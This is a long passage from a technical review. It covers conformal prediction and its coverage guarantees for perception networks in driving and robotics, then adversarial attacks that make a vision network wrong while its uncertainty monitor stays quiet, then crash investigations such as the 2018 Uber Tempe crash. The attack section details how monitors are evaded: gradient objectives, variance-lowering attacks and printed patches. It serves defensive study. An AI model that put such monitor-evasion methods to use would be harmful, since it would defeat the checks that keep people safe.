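*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. An engineer sets aside $n$ labelled examples that the network did not train on. Each example gets a score $s(x,y)$, which is high when the network's output for the input $x$ fits the true answer $y$ badly. The score can be one minus the probability that a classifier assigns to the true class, or the size of a depth network's error in metres.

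The engineer then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

as the threshold $\hat q$. Here $\alpha$ is the accepted error level, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and an error level of 10%, $k$ is 900, so the threshold is the 900th smallest score. For a new input, the output is the set of all answers whose score would be no higher than that:

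$$C(x)=\{\,y : s(x,y)\le\hat q\,\}.$$

If the 900th smallest score of a classifier is 0.85, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15. When the network gives "pedestrian" 0.55, "cyclist" 0.35 and "traffic sign" 0.10, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist". If the 900th smallest error of a depth network is 1.2 metres, an output of 20 metres becomes a range from 18.8 to 21.2 metres.

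That range has the same width for every pixel. If the network also outputs a standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the engineer can divide each error by it before sorting, and the range becomes $\hat y\pm\hat q\hat\sigma$. With $\hat q=2.5$, a standard deviation of 0.4 metres gives a pixel a margin of 1 metre, and a standard deviation of 2 metres gives a margin of 5 metres.

The coverage theorem requires the calibration examples and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. Then

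$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. The proof only uses ranks. Among 1,000 exchangeable scores, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions. It is at or below the 900th smallest calibration score if it takes one of the first 900, which has a probability of 90%.

This argument holds however poor the network or the score is. With a bad score, the sets are still valid but useless. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a score that is random noise, where each set is a random selection of labels just large enough to reach 90% coverage.

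Low error levels need a lot of data, because $k$ can't be larger than $n$. An error level of 1% takes at least 99 examples, and 0.01% takes at least 9,999. With fewer, the only valid set contains every possible answer. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With about 1,000 examples, a single calibration set typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%.

High coverage does not guarantee a high catch rate. A network that is right 92% of the time can meet a 90% coverage target by outputting only its top class. If every set contains one class, a monitor can't use set size to detect the 8% of cases where the network is wrong. The set for a mattress on the road can never contain the right answer, because "mattress" isn't one of the classes.

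### What the guarantee averages over

Suppose a system has 92% coverage in clear weather and 52% in rain. If 5% of cases are in rain, average coverage is $0.95\times92\%+0.05\times52\%=90\%$, so the system meets a 90% target even though almost half of its prediction sets in rain exclude the truth. If the vehicle moves to a place where half of the cases are in rain, average coverage falls to 72%. Only the move violates exchangeability, but coverage in rain is 52% both before and after it.

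This also happens on data that match the calibration set. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) trained networks to estimate a satellite's position and orientation from one camera image. The images came from SPEED+, which combines simulated pictures of a satellite with photographs of a physical model. On simulated images like those used for calibration, a sphere of fixed radius around the estimated position should have contained the true position 90% of the time. It did for 93% of the fifth of images where the satellite was nearest and 81% of the fifth where it was farthest. When the radius grew in proportion to distance, coverage was 74% for the nearest fifth and 96% for the farthest.

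Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every input. Angelopoulos and Bates cite a proof by Vladimir Vovk that no method can guarantee this in general. A camera almost never records the same image twice, so the calibration data contain no earlier errors for the image at hand. Without assumptions about how errors vary between similar images, prediction sets can guarantee 90% coverage for every image only if they are too large to be useful.

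An engineer can achieve coverage for each of a few groups, such as rain, night and long range, by running the whole procedure separately for each one. The vehicle then uses the threshold for its current group, so it must know which group it is in. Taylor and colleagues tried to estimate the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog. Each group also needs enough examples. If 999 examples fall into 20 groups of about 50, no group has enough for an error level of 1%. Errors can still gather in part of a group, such as heavy rain within the rain group.

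### Margins around boxes, objects and people

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) adds margins to the boxes of a camera detector, calibrating each of the four edges separately with an error level of 10%. At least one of the four margins can fail in up to 40% of cases, so the guaranteed coverage for the whole box is 60%. Measured coverage was higher, between 69% and 75% on three driving datasets, because the edges of a box often fail together. To guarantee 90% coverage for the whole box, each edge would need an error level of 2.5%.

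Scaling the margins by a learned standard deviation made them tighter. On KITTI, the average overlap between the true box and the widened one rose from 75% to 80%. On CODA, a dataset the detector had not trained on, it rose from 45% to 51%, while coverage fell from 72% to 70%. But Ries and colleagues calibrated on part of each dataset and tested on the rest, so even the CODA result doesn't show what happens when an engineer calibrates the margins in one place and uses them in another.

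These margins apply only to reported boxes that match a real object, so, as Taylor and colleagues point out, their coverage ignores missed objects. In tests by Mahin and colleagues, YOLO11m missed 64% of people at night. If margins contained the true box for 90% of the people it did find, they would contain it for about 32% of all the people in the scene, and a report of "90% coverage" would still be correct. Taylor and colleagues also cite work by Timans and colleagues in which conformal margins, which again apply only to detected objects, covered 88% of objects in COCO photographs, compared with 21% for intervals from a deep ensemble.

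For the position and orientation of an object, its pose, Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, start from a network that locates known points on the object, such as the corners of a box. For each point $k$, the network outputs a most likely pixel $q_k$ and a probability $p_k$ for that pixel. The score of an image with true points $y_k$ is

$$s=\max_k\,p_k\,\lVert y_k-q_k\rVert ,$$

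which is largest when the network is confident and far off. Calibration then gives each point a disk of radius $\hat q/p_k$. With a threshold of 2 pixels, a point with probability 0.5 gets a radius of 4 pixels, and one with 0.05 gets 40. The output is the set of all poses that place every point inside its disk. If no pose does, the set is empty, which is a useful warning.

Yang and Pavone tested this on eight household objects, using 200 calibration images and a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was around 90% for every object, though it may be slightly inflated because the 200 calibration images were also among the 1,214 test images. When the disks were large, the sets could become uninformative, with a guaranteed limit on the rotation error of 180 degrees, the largest error possible.

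They also note that frames from a single video are usually not exchangeable, because neighbouring frames depend on each other. Their test images avoid this problem because the people who collected them divided the space of viewpoints into equal pieces and took at most one image from each.

Robots that work next to people need much higher coverage. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) describes conformal sets around a person's estimated current and near-future joint positions. The comparison method also starts from a conformal set, with a target of 99.99%, but then assumes that the person could move in any direction at 2 metres per second, as in the safety standard ISO 13855, which adds 0.4 metres to every radius after 0.2 seconds. The sets based on predicted movement had a median volume 7.6 times smaller. Of the versions tested, only one that used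 a Gaussian formula without calibration failed to keep the estimated rate of dangerous failures below one per million hours.

### Controlling misses and false alarms

To include missed objects in the guarantee, the calibration has to set the detector's own confidence threshold. Conformal risk control does this. For each calibration image, the engineer calculates the share of real objects that the detector misses at a threshold $\tau$, and averages the shares over $n$ images to get $\hat R(\tau)$. The chosen threshold is the highest one for which

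$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

The second term counts the new image as if the detector missed everything in it. With 99 calibration images and a budget of 20%, the average share of missed objects on those images must be at most 19.2%. If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the expected share of missed objects in a new image is then within the budget.

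The result is an average over images, so missing the only pedestrian in one image counts the same as missing all 20 cars in another. Some budgets are also impossible to meet. Taylor and colleagues used a detector that missed more than 10% of the objects even at its lowest threshold, so no threshold could have met a 10% budget. They describe a similar problem in work by Andéol and colleagues on railway signals, which kept the detector's threshold fixed and enlarged the boxes until they covered enough of the signals. This method can't help when an image has no boxes, and two of the three detectors could not meet the budget.

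The guarantee doesn't limit false boxes. Taylor and colleagues therefore propose to let the engineer choose a number $\lambda$ of false boxes that are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a box has a probability $p$ of being real, keeping it costs $1-p$ false boxes on average, and dropping it costs $\lambda p$. The system should keep the box if

$$p\ge\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=10$, it keeps every box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. This makes the trade-off explicit but gives up the guarantee on misses unless a second calibration step, which they plan to add, restores it. The method also depends on accurate probabilities, and their estimates were too low in fog.

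Risk control also works for segmentation. The engineer lowers the threshold for marking a pixel until the share of the object missed, on average, is within the budget. Taylor and colleagues cite a medical example by Blot and colleagues that aimed to find 90% of polyp pixels. A version that adapts to each image found 90.6%, and 46% of the pixels it marked were correct, compared with 40% for a single threshold.

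A monitor can use conformal prediction to limit false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) describes a monitor for a two-armed robot, with a threshold calibrated only on successful runs. The monitor flags a new run if its highest score exceeds the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the highest scores from those runs, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$. The catch rate has no such guarantee because the calibration data contain no failures. Guaranteeing a catch rate by the same method would require a set of failures exchangeable with future ones. That set could not include errors that receive no score, such as missed objects.

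### Coverage after a change of conditions

The most detailed recent measurements come from *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026), which applies Yang and Pavone's method to SPEED+. Chenni et al. trained and calibrated on simulated images, then tested on real photographs taken in diffuse light and in harsh, direct light. A silent failure here is a set that contains some poses but not the true one.

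| Target coverage | Diffuse light: coverage | Empty set | Silent failure | Harsh light: coverage | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

At a target of 95%, coverage was 97% in both kinds of light, so the system would have passed a test at that level. The loss of coverage depends strongly on the target because the network was very accurate on most simulated images. In two example images, the disks had a median radius below 4 pixels at a 70% target and about 11 pixels at a 90% target. The larger errors on real photographs easily exceed the smaller radius.

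The empty sets work as a monitor. At the 90% target, they flagged 59% of the photographs whose sets missed the correct label in diffuse light and 47% in harsh light. The other sets that missed the correct label looked normal.

Dolgov found a much greater loss of coverage on the same photographs with a simpler network. A cone of 26 to 33 degrees around the estimated orientation contained the true orientation in about 90% of simulated images, as intended, but in only 21% to 38% of the photographs in diffuse light and 9% to 15% in harsh light. To restore 90% coverage in harsh light, one version would have needed a cone of about 160 degrees, which includes 78% of all possible orientations. Dolgov calls the network a diagnostic baseline and not a usable navigator, so the size of the loss is weak evidence about better systems.

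Coverage is hard to interpret without the size of the prediction sets. A cruder version of the network had coverage of 53% to 71% in harsh light, which made it seem more robust, but its cones extended 124 to 139 degrees from their centre and included about half of all orientations.

Taylor and colleagues calibrated a single threshold on a mixture of road scenes in fog, rain, snow and sandstorms, with a limit of 20% missed objects. In fog, the detector missed 25%, and it exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. The average over the mixture may still have met the limit, so the fog result alone doesn't show that the guarantee failed. The extra misses at night with their threshold from clear days do show a loss of the guarantee, because the calibration data contained no night scenes.

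A shift can also raise coverage. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test on predicted paths of road users. Sets calibrated on traffic below 5 metres per second covered 89.7% of slow traffic and 99.8% of faster traffic, which tends to drive straighter. This probably shows only that the shift was towards easier cases, though the paper takes it as evidence that coverage survives a change of speed. Calibrating on fast traffic and testing on slow traffic could well have lowered coverage. The paper also reports an average coverage of 90.9% for pedestrians in scenes the network had not trained on, but the calibration data came from those same scenes.

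### What each repair needs

If an engineer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this in 2019. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to the density ratio

$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)},$$

which measures how much more common such an input is in use than in the calibration data. The threshold is then a quantile of the weighted scores. In the rain example, rain goes from 5% of cases to 50%, so each rainy example gets a weight of 10 and each clear one a weight of 0.53. Average coverage returns to 90%. However, about 50 rainy examples now carry half of the total weight, and the 999 examples are only as informative as about 190 equally weighted ones. The new 90% is still an average over rain and clear weather.

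Reweighting assumes that the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between inputs and correct answers has not. It also needs an accurate density ratio, which is hard to estimate for whole images. If the calibration data contain no snow, reweighting cannot correct for its absence. Dolgov did not use the method on SPEED+ because the simulated and real images barely overlap. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) relaxes the first two requirements by guaranteeing coverage for every shift in a class that the engineer specifies, including shifts that change the relation between inputs and answers. The density ratios in that class must have an upper limit, which excludes conditions that never occur in the calibration data.

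Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 that the loss of coverage has a limit even without exchangeability. Chenni and colleagues give a version for scores:

$$P\bigl(Y\in C(X)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha-d_{TV},$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the scores in calibration and in use, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Going from 5% to 50% rain changes the mix by 45 percentage points, so the distance is at most 0.45 and coverage is at least 45%. The actual coverage in the example is 72%. The bound is correct but loose, and an engineer can't calculate the distance without labelled data from the new conditions.

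A related method gives less weight to calibration examples that are probably unlike the current case. Taylor and colleagues cite a test by Farinhas and colleagues on artificial time series with sudden changes, in which the method reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, just under the 20% limit. The weights are heuristic because the distances that would justify them are unknown.

Another option is to make the calibration data look like the new conditions. Chenni and colleagues used a network to make their simulated images look like the real photographs while keeping the satellite's pose, and therefore the label, unchanged. At the 90% target, coverage rose to about 93% in both kinds of light, and silent failures fell to about 3%. But the sets were much larger. In the two example images, the median disk radius grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. Empty sets flagged about the same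 share of the remaining failures as before, so the gain came from wider sets rather than better warnings. The method also needed unlabelled photographs of the target conditions. Chenni and colleagues used the test photographs themselves, which they acknowledge is a favourable setting.

Improving the network on the new images does not remove the need to recalibrate. Dolgov adjusted the network's internal normalisation to unlabelled real photographs. This reduced the errors, but coverage with the old cones rose only to 24–40% in diffuse light and 11–20% in harsh light.

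*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) calibrates on unlabelled images from the new conditions. It uses the classifier's own outputs as labels and makes them more random where the classifier is unsure. On small-image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. The method probably handles confident errors poorly, because a mattress that the classifier confidently labels "road" would enter the calibration data as a correct example.

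An engineer who doesn't know which conditions to expect can calibrate for the worst of several. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) compares methods on changing mixtures of 26 groups of images. Standard conformal prediction missed its coverage target on some mixtures. Calibrating for the worst case met the target on all of them, but coverage was far above the target, so the prediction sets were larger than necessary.

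Online adjustment needs no model of the shift at all. In the method that Gibbs and Candès published in 2021, the system changes its error level after every case:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set excluded the truth and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the steps. With a target of 10% and $\gamma=0.005$, each error lowers the level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over a long period, the share of errors approaches 10% however the conditions change.

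The correction comes only after errors have occurred. If coverage drops to 52% when rain starts, it takes at least 26 cases, including a dozen errors, to bring the error level from 10% down to 5%. The system also has to find out whether each prediction set contained the true outcome. For predicted paths, it can check after a few seconds, when it has seen the path the other vehicle took. A spacecraft in orbit has no labels to compare its estimates with, as Dolgov notes, and a car that misses a pedestrian gets no feedback unless a later frame or another sensor reveals the person in time.

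## Attacks that fool a network and its uncertainty estimate together

Unlike rain or darkness, an attack can target the monitor deliberately. An attacker can search for a change to the scene or the image data that makes the network give a wrong output with low estimated uncertainty, so the monitor accepts the error.

### One search for both goals

A network calculates its output and its uncertainty from the same image, and both calculations are differentiable. An attacker who knows the network can therefore work out how a tiny change in each pixel would affect either one, and pursue both goals with a single objective:

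$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\bigl(f(x+\delta),\,t\bigr)+\lambda\,U(x+\delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image $x$, $t$ is the wrong output the attacker wants, $L$ measures how far the network's output is from $t$, $U$ is the uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the goals. No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 is eight brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

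Randomness in the network doesn't prevent these attacks. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) describes an attacker who chooses a whole probability distribution as the target, such as 99% "road", and uses random samples of the network's predictions to steer its output to that target.

A small attack can change the network's label but leave its confidence low enough for a monitor to reject the output. Suppose the raw score for "obstacle" is 3 higher than the score for "road", which gives "obstacle" a confidence of 0.95. If the attacker changes the image just enough that "road" leads by 0.1, the network labels the obstacle "road" with a confidence of only 0.52, and the monitor will probably reject the output. If the attacker continues until "road" leads by 3, the confidence is 0.95 again and the monitor accepts the output. This requires a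 change to the image about twice as large, if the scores change in proportion to the pixels.

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, observed that uncertainty rises as an attack flips the label and falls afterwards. They also describe a dropout-based check that caught 96% of attacked CIFAR-10 images with a 1% false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack that also reduced the dropout variance. It got past the check 98% of the time, though it needed notably larger changes to the images.

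Some attacks lower uncertainty without being designed to. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that three standard attacks, with perturbations limited to 1/255, reduced both CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its predictions on most of 16 datasets. In other tests, uncertainty rose. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) gives an example in which an attack made the network mislabel an image but raised its dropout uncertainty from 0.22 to 2.45, and a stronger attack raised it to 5.61. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) found much higher dropout uncertainty when fake points contaminated LiDAR data. Monitoring uncertainty may catch such attacks, but these results don't show what happens when the attacker also tries to lower it.

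### Attacking only the uncertainty

An attacker can also leave the network's errors unchanged and stop the monitor from detecting them. Ledda and colleagues distinguish attacks that lower uncertainty, which let errors through, from attacks that raise it, which make good outputs look unreliable and might cause a car to brake constantly. They tested only attacks that lower uncertainty.

The attacks on CIFAR-10 targeted Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of five networks and DUQ, a single network that measures how far an image's features lie from the centre of each class. Perturbation limits ranged from 1/255 to 8/255. The most effective attack on dropout and ensembles pushed every dropout run or ensemble member towards the class that was already most likely. At 8/255, this reduced the variance to around 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout and 0.000001 for ensembles, with no loss of accuracy.

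If every image changed in the same way, an engineer might compensate with a lower threshold. Ledda and colleagues therefore also mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from the unfamiliar classes of CIFAR-100, and attacked only the unfamiliar ones. Without the attack, the uncertainty scores worked reasonably well for rejecting unfamiliar images. As the limit on the attack grew, rejecting images by their scores began to remove the familiar ones first.

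They also attacked a segmenter with dropout on photographs of everyday objects, limiting the perturbation to 2/255. Minimising the variance directly left high uncertainty along the edges of objects. Pushing every pixel towards the most common class, usually "background", lowered the uncertainty everywhere. If this attack made a network label an object on the road as background, the uncertainty estimate would not flag the error. Pushing pixels towards a wrong label instead did not lower uncertainty as much. The published evidence consists of two example images.

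Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the ranking of predictions by confidence. Their method raises the network's confidence in wrong labels and lowers it in correct ones, and shrinks any change to the input that would alter a label. The network makes the same errors as before, but the monitor can't find them.

The attacker knows the network completely. The measure of damage is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over accepting the most confident 1% of predictions, then the most confident 2%, and so on up to 100%. A random ranking would give about the network's overall error rate, which is 22% to 24% for the networks in the table.

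| ImageNet classifier | No attack | Limit 0.0005 | Limit 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet50 | 7.0% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Ensemble of 3 | 6.5% | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 6.4% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 6.3% | 13.4% | 51.1% |

At the larger limit, the rankings are far worse than random. If a network with an error rate of 24% ranked every error above every correct label, the average would be 58%, so the attack on the single ResNet50 almost completely reversed its ranking. For another network, EfficientNet, nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

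Monte Carlo dropout didn't prevent the attack either. Attacks on the ordinary softmax score with dropout switched off often did more damage than direct attacks on the dropout uncertainty, so an attacker may not need to know how the monitor measures uncertainty.

However, the attacker has to know which predictions are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that the attacker could identify them with a more accurate model, or could raise confidence in one label whether or not it is right. For example, an attacker who wants a car to ignore obstacles could raise its confidence in "road".

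Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more resilient than single networks, and larger ensembles more resilient still. Ledda and colleagues ranked ensembles as the least robust of the methods they tested, though they also expect larger ensembles to do better. The two studies measured different things. Ledda and colleagues emphasise how far the variance falls, while Galil and El-Yaniv emphasise how well the average confidence ranks errors. In the table, ensembles have a large advantage only at the smaller limit, perhaps because members that tend to share errors are also vulnerable to the same changes.

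### What adversarial training does

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks that change a network's predicted label. At each training step, it searches for the small change to each image that most increases the loss, then trains the network on the changed images.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that this also protects the uncertainty estimate, because it makes networks less confident. In their two-class analysis, if the true probability of a class is $z$ and an attacker can shift the network's probability by $\beta$, the best output is

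$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1).$$

With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$, the network should output 0.74 instead of 0.9. An attacker then has to move the output further to make the network look certain. Making it look uncertain requires moving the image towards the boundary between classes, which adversarial training makes harder.

They tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers by perturbing images to push the entropy of each prediction as low and as high as they could. For CIFAR-10 networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the average gap between the lowest and highest entropy ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, out of a possible 2.30, excluding one network whose result they consider unreliable. For ImageNet networks, with a limit of 4/255, the gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27, out of a possible 6.91. They tested no networks without adversarial training, so these figures don't show how much of the protection came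 from it.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee a useful monitor, since a network that gave every image the same entropy would have a gap of zero. The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest reliable gap had some of the highest entropy on unattacked images.

A test on unfamiliar images is more informative. Six of the networks separated CIFAR-10 images from new CIFAR-100 classes with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84. When the attacker lowered the entropy of the unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the networks and to 0.35 for the sixth. So the adversarially trained networks could usually still separate the two sets to some extent, but much less well than before the attack.

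Galil and El-Yaniv also tried their attack on an adversarially trained EfficientNet and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. At a limit of 0.0005, however, the average error rate among accepted predictions was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version. At 0.005, both were above 55%.

*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) describes training a segmenter on images altered by two extra networks. These networks change the colours and shapes of objects to weaken the link between the segmenter's uncertainty and its accuracy.

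### From pixels to printed patches

The changes in these tests are digital and spread across the image. In the full-access attack on EfficientNet with a limit of 0.005, the average change was about 0.0026, less than one brightness step. Such a change probably wouldn't survive being printed and photographed, so the attacker would need access to the image data between the camera and the network.

The attacker doesn't always need to know the network's internals. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested an attacker who could see only the target network's predicted labels and who designed the changes on ten other networks. With the changes limited to 0.05, the attack raised EfficientNet's average error rate among accepted predictions from 6.9% to 30.1%, still worse than a random ranking. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) describes attacks that need only repeated queries to a detector. In one example, changing only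 pixels outside an object's box made the detection disappear. Some attacks also work across many images. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports one digital pattern that cut the overlap between predicted and true areas from 78% to 4% and also degraded other models.

A printed patch is visible and covers only part of the scene, but anyone who can reach the object can attach one. An attacker targeting a detector doesn't have to fool the uncertainty estimate separately, because if the patch pushes the object's score below the reporting threshold, the detector reports no box for the monitor to check.

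Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, drove a camera towards a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch had no effect on an undefended YOLO detector from 20 to 12 metres away. It succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames within 4 metres. In a separate third-party test with a car driving at 20 km/h, two patches succeeded in 72% and 76% of frames. These attacks thus worked on the road as well as on a computer, although their effect depended strongly on distance.

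Their defence generates ten detectors, each with slightly different weights and its own way of scrambling the pixels, and compares their scores at each position before discarding any boxes. A patch rarely suppresses an object equally in all ten, so the defence treats widely differing scores as a warning and keeps the box even if it scores low. The table shows how often patches succeeded when Wu and colleagues added them to images digitally.

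| Attacked object | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | Ten varied detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 73% | 19% | 20% |
| Person | 69% | 68% | 17% |
| Traffic light | 73% | 48% | 20% |
| Car | 91% | 61% | 25% |

Adversarial training worked well on the kind of object it covered but barely worked on people. The varied detectors, which had never trained on attacks, helped with every object, but they cut the speed on a vehicle computer from 67 frames per second to 5. A faster version runs them only when an object the car was tracking suddenly disappears, so it can't help with an object the car never detected.

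Wu and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence except for its random numbers. Success against the stop sign rose from 20% to at most 26%, and penalising disagreement between the detectors did not raise it further. This is encouraging, but it shows only that this search failed. When the attacker optimised a patch against ten generated detectors instead of two, the patch's success against even the undefended detector fell from 62% to 22%, which suggests that the search was working poorly.

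### What a defender can rely on

Maag, Resner and Fischer (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation via Uncertainty Estimation*, make a strong case for using uncertainty to detect attacks. They attacked five segmenters on Cityscapes, sometimes with the aim of erasing all pedestrians, and trained simple classifiers to recognise attacked images from the segmenter's uncertainty. With the best threshold, the classifiers' average accuracy was 89%. But they assume that the attacker, who may know everything about the segmenter, doesn't know about the check. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out that checks that look convincing against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them. Adding a step that isn't differentiable, such as image compression, doesn't prevent this, because attackers can approximate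 it.

A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on keeping the defense secret. Maag and colleagues describe a certified radius for each pixel. No change to the image within that radius can alter the pixel's predicted class, so an attacker who stays within it can't create a new error at that pixel. But the guarantee doesn't cover confidence, so it doesn't rule out an attack like Galil and El-Yaniv's, which makes an existing error look certain. It also doesn't apply to patches, which change pixels by far more than a small radius allows.

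Checking the output with a different kind of network makes an attack harder. When Galil and El-Yaniv attacked an ensemble of five ResNet50s without access to it, image changes designed on other ResNet50s raised the average error rate among accepted predictions from 6% to 38%. Changes designed on other architectures raised it to 29%, so the difference in architecture weakened the attack but didn't stop it. An attacker can also target both networks from the start. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes one camouflage pattern optimised against both a detector and a segmenter, and another optimised against both a detector and a depth network.

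## What crash investigations show about confident misperception

The best-documented crashes of automated cars involved no attacker. The official findings give no confidence score for any of the perception errors below, so the common description of these cars as "confidently wrong" is an inference. Investigators can more often establish whether the failure was in perception, in predicting how an object would move, or in planning the car's response. In most of these cars, a human driver was also supposed to catch the mistakes.

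### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
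|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

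Radar detected the woman first, and LiDAR supplied all the later labels. The system kept detecting her after that but never labelled her a pedestrian.

The wrong labels mattered because the system predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its class, and it discarded the earlier positions whenever the label changed. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no known movement. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough for the system to build up a track, it assumed that an object in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other" and treated them as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had labelled the person a pedestrian continuously. The NTSB attributed the failure to a design that did not account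 for jaywalking.

The perception system therefore misclassified her but located her roughly correctly. A correct prediction of her path could still have saved her. The system limited its braking to 7 m/s² and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car at 71 km/h needs about 42 metres to stop. The car had about 47 metres left 2.5 seconds before impact, but the system predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

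The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away. It was designed to wait one second before braking, and it did not alert the operator during that time. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could not avoid a collision within the system's braking limits, and in that case the design allowed only an audible alert and a gradual slowdown. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, excluding brake response time. Immediate full braking might not have prevented the collision, but it would have made the impact much less severe.

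The operator was looking down towards her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. Fortune (2019) reported that she had been watching a video. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

This crash doesn't look like a typical silent failure, because the changing labels suggest that the system was uncertain. But the NTSB published no confidence scores, and a system can switch between two labels while being highly confident in each. A monitor that checked labels for consistency over time, like the rule-based one in *Taming Silent Failures*, could have raised an alarm from 5.2 seconds before impact. That alarm's usefulness to Uber would have depended on how often the labels of harmless objects also changed,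 which the NTSB's findings don't include. The one-second delay suggests that Uber already had more alarms than it could act on.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as the limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. According to Fortune, the company told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber's own estimate covers many changes together, so it doesn't show how much any one of them would have helped.

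### The 2016 Tesla crash

The crash that Kendall and Gal used to argue for uncertainty estimates is harder to interpret. In May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, in front of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot driver assistance switched on. The car went under the trailer at about 119 km/h without braking, killing its driver.

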